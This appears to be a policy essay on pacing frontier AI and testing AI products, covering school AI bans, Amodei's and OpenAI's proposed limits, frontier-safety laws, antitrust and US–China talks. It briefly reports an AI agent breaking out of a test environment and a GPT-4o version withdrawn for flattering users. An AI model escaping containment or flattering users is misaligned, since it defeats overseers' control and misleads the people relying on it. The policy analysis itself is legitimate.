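Harrison.ai is right that waiting for approval can harm patients, but its figures don't show that approval is the main obstacle. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. If hospitals still use AI for only 1% of the work, cost, payment rules or doubts about the products may also be holding them back. But the number of cleared devices doesn't show how many companies never applied.

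Less than five months after refusing the petition, the FDA asked whether monitoring products after sale might justify accepting more uncertainty beforehand. Innolitics favours this trade-off because a study before sale tests only one version of a product, while monitoring continues through every update. The trade-off would also save Innolitics' clients money before launch. Lenz writes that the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

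The problem in the mammogram example is worse for companion chatbots, because no examination of a lonely 15-year-old can show whether an app caused the loneliness, whereas a doctor can order a biopsy. Monitoring can replace part of a trial if it includes a comparison group, like the applicants waiting in the last stage of the invented example. Without one, monitoring will mostly detect harms that are sudden, obvious or already known.

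### Schools that set their own conditions

Doctors and insurers can refuse to recommend or pay for a drug that the FDA has approved, and AI Now considers this an important second line of defence. Schools can similarly refuse to recommend or pay for AI products without waiting for a regulator.

The two largest American school districts did so on 2 September 2026. New York City imposed a one-year ban on using generative AI at school for children in preschool through eighth grade, with exceptions such as tools for students with disabilities. The ban affects nearly 600,000 children, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city also banned companion chatbots in every grade. It did allow five supervised pilots for up to 50,000 high school students.

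Los Angeles blocked generative AI on district devices for an estimated 378,000 students while a committee works on a policy, as Dale reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. In Chicago, school board candidates have been signing a pledge to demand a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he had not seen a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference*, 2026). His remark puts the burden of proof on the product, but the city has not announced what result would lead it to end or extend the ban. A coalition of parents, teachers, students and experts will assess the year and make recommendations.

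Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that even supporters of the ban have complained that the city has no metrics for evaluating the tools. Both districts had blocked ChatGPT before, in the winter of 2022–23. By May 2023, New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" it, though nobody had yet run a long trial in schools.

The bans are also easy to get around. In Los Angeles, students can still use AI on their own phones and laptops unless they sign in with a district account. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reports that Google shows AI summaries in its search results, and that the district could only tell students not to interact with them. Even so, a parent campaigner told Klein that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features from their products. Companies that want to sell to New York's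 schools have a strong reason to make such changes.

New York's pilots will provide little evidence about the younger children the ban covers, because the pilots take place only in high schools. They also give students little exposure to AI. Students may use Edia, a mathematics tutor, for at most 20 minutes a week, or about 12 hours over a 36-week school year. The students in Sierra Leone had a target of 12 hours in eight weeks.

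The city could still use the pilots to test whether the tools help students learn. Each school would have at most five classes of about 30 students, so reaching 50,000 students would take more than 300 high schools. That is well above the 188 needed to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations in the earlier example. Officials could choose by lottery which schools start now and which start next year, then give students in both groups the same exam, taken without AI. Before seeing the scores, they would have to announce how large a gain would justify keeping each tool.

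## Rules that would slow all developers together

New York City can decide which AI tools its schools use, but it can't stop developers that run long trials from losing other customers to those that don't. A rule that made every developer wait could prevent those losses. Companies, their employees and politicians proposed several such rules in 2026. Almost all aim to slow the building of more capable models, so they may do little to reveal how years of use affect people.

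### What a common rule needs

A common rule needs a limit that everyone can measure, such as a number of days or an amount of computing power. Somebody outside the company must be able to check that it obeys, and cheating must lead to a larger loss than gain. If cheating brings in g and inspectors catch it with probability q, a fine of F deters a company that cares only about money when

q × F > g

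If releasing a model two months early is worth $500 million and inspectors catch one cheat in four, the fine has to exceed $2 billion to deter cheating. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, allows at most $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The European Union's AI Act lets regulators fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. Anthropic took in $17 billion that quarter, and at that rate 3% of a year's turnover would be just over $2 billion, which is barely enough. Neither law requires a two-month wait. A regulator that can also order a company to withdraw a model can deter cheating with smaller fines, because withdrawal takes away much of the gain.

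Even a rule that everyone obeys can change who is ahead. If a 90-day wait applies only to the most capable models, a company three months behind the leader can use the time to catch up. Leading companies will therefore want the rule to cover their closest rivals, including foreign ones.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's speed limit

*Pacing the Frontier*, published by AI company employees in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, in case the world needs them. It does not propose a limit. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

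The signers included several chief scientists but were a small share of the companies' staff. A count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* puts them at 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence could wipe out humanity, complained that the letter's wording made the danger sound manageable. But a milder letter could attract people who disagree about whether it is time to slow down.

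In September, Amodei went further and proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not say what the limits should be.

In November, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. According to Parekh's summary, a company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model, started using one internally, or released one. Government testers or licensed outsiders could block training or release. The law would also use capability thresholds to hold back any model whose safety had not kept pace with its abilities.

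The most specific part of the plan is a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, compared with the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. Measuring the wait is easier than deciding what makes a model "significantly more capable", or whether an engineer asking it for help with code is improving the current product or building its successor. Evaluators inside the company could look at how staff used the model, which is one reason the plan depends on them.

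### OpenAI's limits and the trouble with perplexity

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they describe human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

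OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, a tester looks at the probability p that the model gave to each word that actually came next. The loss L is the average of −ln p over the whole text, and

perplexity = e^L

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. A lower perplexity is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as a shared measure a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He published OpenAI's scores even though they would help competitors see how its models compared, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

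On 4 December, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's scores in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and offers to work on shared measures. But he argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Developers measure loss after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to write code or solve scientific problems. A company that reached the limit could therefore stop improving its pretrained model and put the computing power into reinforcement learning instead.

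The comparison also depends on how each model divides text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 2,000. If the first has a perplexity of 16 per token, the second has a perplexity of 4. Testers can correct for this by measuring loss per character, but they would also need a common text that no developer had used in training.

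Perplexity is even less useful for protecting users. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users probably had the same pretraining loss as the version it replaced, because the fault came from later training. A companion chatbot could make users dependent on it even if its underlying model were far below any limit on intelligence.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rule. The company did say it wanted a shared rule to keep careful companies from falling behind. In September, after an agent broke out of a test environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models, by its own account "at a real competitive cost".

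### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026). The bill has not become law. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

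The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | What it would limit | How long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nothing yet | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei, September | The rate at which AI improves | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei, November | Using a new model to build the next | Perhaps 60 to 90 days | A significantly more capable model |
| Amodei, November | Training or release | Until safety catches up | Capability thresholds |
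| OpenAI, November | How far AI exceeds human ability | Until safeguards are adequate | Thresholds based partly on perplexity |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September | Superintelligence and its precursors | A ban, plus a pause in advanced development | Listed traits of the system |

The stated triggers are all things a model can do, not effects on users such as a rise in depression or a fall in the time teenagers spend with friends.

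### What the laws require

Laws on frontier AI that are in force or about to be mostly require companies to disclose their plans for preventing disasters. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But developers write their own frameworks, and the law doesn't set a level of risk at which developers must stop.

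The definitions in SB 53 exclude almost every slow effect on health. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. If a chatbot made a million teenagers lonelier over three years, there would be no single incident to report. Sixty suicides in separate homes would probably not qualify either, because although they exceed the threshold for deaths, they would not count as one incident.

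New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, has much the same focus as California's law. Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Audits should make it harder for developers to ignore their published safety plans, but they won't produce a study of users unless the law or the plan calls for one.

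The lawmakers who led the drafting of what they call the three strongest state frontier AI laws don't think these laws are enough. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged developers to work together because, they said, only coordinated pacing was likely to prevent a catastrophe.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering long-term health. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include foreseeable negative effects on public health and on society as a whole. The accompanying voluntary code of practice lists risks to public mental health among those developers should consider. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines.

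But the act doesn't specify how long a study must last, whether it needs a comparison group or what result would keep a product off the market. A risk also counts as systemic only if it is specific to the model's advanced capabilities, and a companion app can foster dependence without such capabilities. The act separately bans AI that exploits children's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. A regulator would need evidence to enforce that ban when the harm develops slowly, but companies have no clear duty to collect such evidence. The Commission could probably ask for longer studies of some models without new legislation, but it would have to specify what it wanted.

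In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks, and Nolan reports that officials restricted frontier models with few rules or explanations. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, The Information, 2026). A secret standard can delay a model, but developers can't tell whether it applies equally to them and their competitors.

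| Law or framework | In effect from | Main duty | Long study of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety plan and report incidents | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and report incidents | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Yearly outside audits from 2028 | No known requirement |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Not explicitly required |
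| US voluntary framework | June 2026 | None; early government access is optional | No published requirement |

Laws on companion chatbots address the problem more directly. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion services to remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Like OpenAI's counts of users in crisis, those figures won't show whether the chatbot caused the crisis.

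Keeping consumer protection separate from frontier safety is partly deliberate. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let states keep regulating child safety and consumer protection. This makes sense because the two subjects need different tests. But it also means that the companies' best-known plans for slowing down leave others to deal with long-term harm to users.

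### Weeks of delay and a year of study

Thirty days before release is enough time to test whether a model can break into a computer or help someone make a weapon, if the testers have prepared. Researchers could run a four-week trial on loneliness or attachment in 60 to 90 days if they had already recruited the participants. A 12-month trial would take at least four times as long as the wait Amodei proposes, and a study of how teenagers learn to make friends would take years.

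Amodei's wait would limit how the developer uses a new model in research. The company could still sell that model from the first day unless another rule blocked its release, so a parent worried about a companion chatbot would gain no time from the wait.

Slower development could still help long-term research indirectly. OpenAI released six numbered successors to GPT-5 in a year, about one every two months. If a rule added 60 to 90 days to each interval, the company would release two or three a year, and the results of a long trial would stay relevant for longer. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because many releases are modest improvements that wouldn't trigger the rule, and a company could change a chatbot's personality as often as it liked.

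A common rule on products would deal with the problem more directly. A country could require every companion app that accepts teenagers to pass the same year-long trial, and tell app stores not to list those that haven't. Regulators could check compliance by looking in an app store, whereas checking a limit on training requires access to data centres and secret models. Companies could also keep training new models during the trial.

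### Antitrust law

An agreement among AI companies to release fewer models may look to a court much like an agreement among all of a country's car makers to sell fewer cars, which would raise prices and hurt buyers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Lawfare explains that courts treat plainly anti-competitive deals, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, but weigh the benefits of most other agreements against the harm. It is hard to say which approach a court would take to a coordinated pause.

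Good intentions may not be enough to make an agreement among developers to slow down legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, partly because the society believed low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and AI companies now make a similar argument about their race.

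In June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it. A lawsuit filed by 21 September, nine days after Amodei's first essay, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The heads of rival companies had publicly praised Amodei's plan, but that does not mean they agreed to carry it out.

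AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some senators had tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

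Lawyers also disagree about whether an exemption is necessary. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether existing law could already distinguish a genuine, narrow safety agreement from a harmful one. It is safer for companies to ask the government to set the limit. If Congress imposed the same wait on all of them, they would not need an agreement with one another.

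Antitrust law is a much smaller obstacle to joint research on users. A 1984 American law requires courts to weigh the benefits of a joint research project and protects companies that register one with the government from triple damages. Several chatbot makers could run a year-long user trial together with little legal risk, as long as they didn't use it to agree on prices or launch dates.

### Who should set the pace

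*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that companies bend regulation to serve themselves. Anthropic could gain from a rule that froze the industry while Anthropic was ahead, or from testing requirements that a smaller rival couldn't afford.

The charge is only partly convincing against the plan. The rules would apply to companies at or near the frontier, so they would spare most start-ups, and the wait would hold back whichever company had the best model. A smaller company might still struggle once it approached the frontier. The charge is more convincing against a broad antitrust exemption, which could let the leading companies choose the limits among themselves.

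Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, thinks Amodei is sincere but shouldn't design the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects most to the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but banks accept supervisors because governments require them and can impose heavy penalties. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf predicts that an evaluator who sits beside its staff, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a huge fraud.

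METR's work at Anthropic supports some of this criticism. Its evaluators had unusual access to the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose Anthropic's cuts, but readers can't check how well the missing evidence supports those conclusions.

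Karpf was writing about the September plan, in which Anthropic accepted evaluators voluntarily. The November plan addresses part of his objection, since it would make evaluators compulsory and let them block a model. The plan would work better if a public body chose the evaluators, paid them and received their full reports. Companies could then protect trade secrets from competitors while still disclosing them to the regulator.

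The political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes leaving the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments (Landemore, 2026, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*). An assembly might be well suited to judging how much risk to children is acceptable in return for a benefit to adults, because that is not a technical question. It would still need a government to enforce its decisions.

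### Models anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's internal numbers, or weights, so that anyone can run and alter it. A government can tell the developer to delay publication, but once people have copies, nobody can make them wait 90 days before using the model to build another. If the best open-weight models are a few months behind the most advanced models, a long halt that didn't cover open-weight developers would let those developers catch up.

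The companies disagree about how to treat these models. Willison (2026) describes an industry letter defending them that Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, but warned that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

Open-weight models are less of a problem for rules about products. A few determined teenagers will run an AI companion on their own computers, but most will use a company's app. Regulators can require that company to run a trial, whether it built the underlying model or downloaded it.

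### Checking on another country

A country that slows down wants proof that its rivals have done the same. The usual proposal is to track the specialized chips used in training. Large training runs need many thousands of them, in buildings that use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could count the chips and examine records of how they were used.

A limit on computing power becomes less effective over time, however, because developers find ways to get the same ability from less computing. If better methods halve the computing needed each year, then after three years a developer within a fixed limit could build a model that would once have taken eight times as much computing. For this reason, an employee of METR whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks perplexity is a better basis for pacing. But a foreign inspector would have to test a secret model to check its perplexity, which is more intrusive than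 counting chips.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation instead of waiting for an international agreement. A country that had already inspected its own developers would know which methods worked and could share them with other countries. A long domestic halt would not remove the fear of falling behind other countries, so this approach best suits short waits and product rules.

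### What the United States and China agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

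Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026). Two years earlier, the White House had put in writing that President Biden and Xi wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

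Neither government has announced a limit on training, a right to inspect the other's data centres or a penalty for cheating. The reported terms don't cover AI users' health either, though each country can regulate companion apps without the other's consent, as China and California already do.
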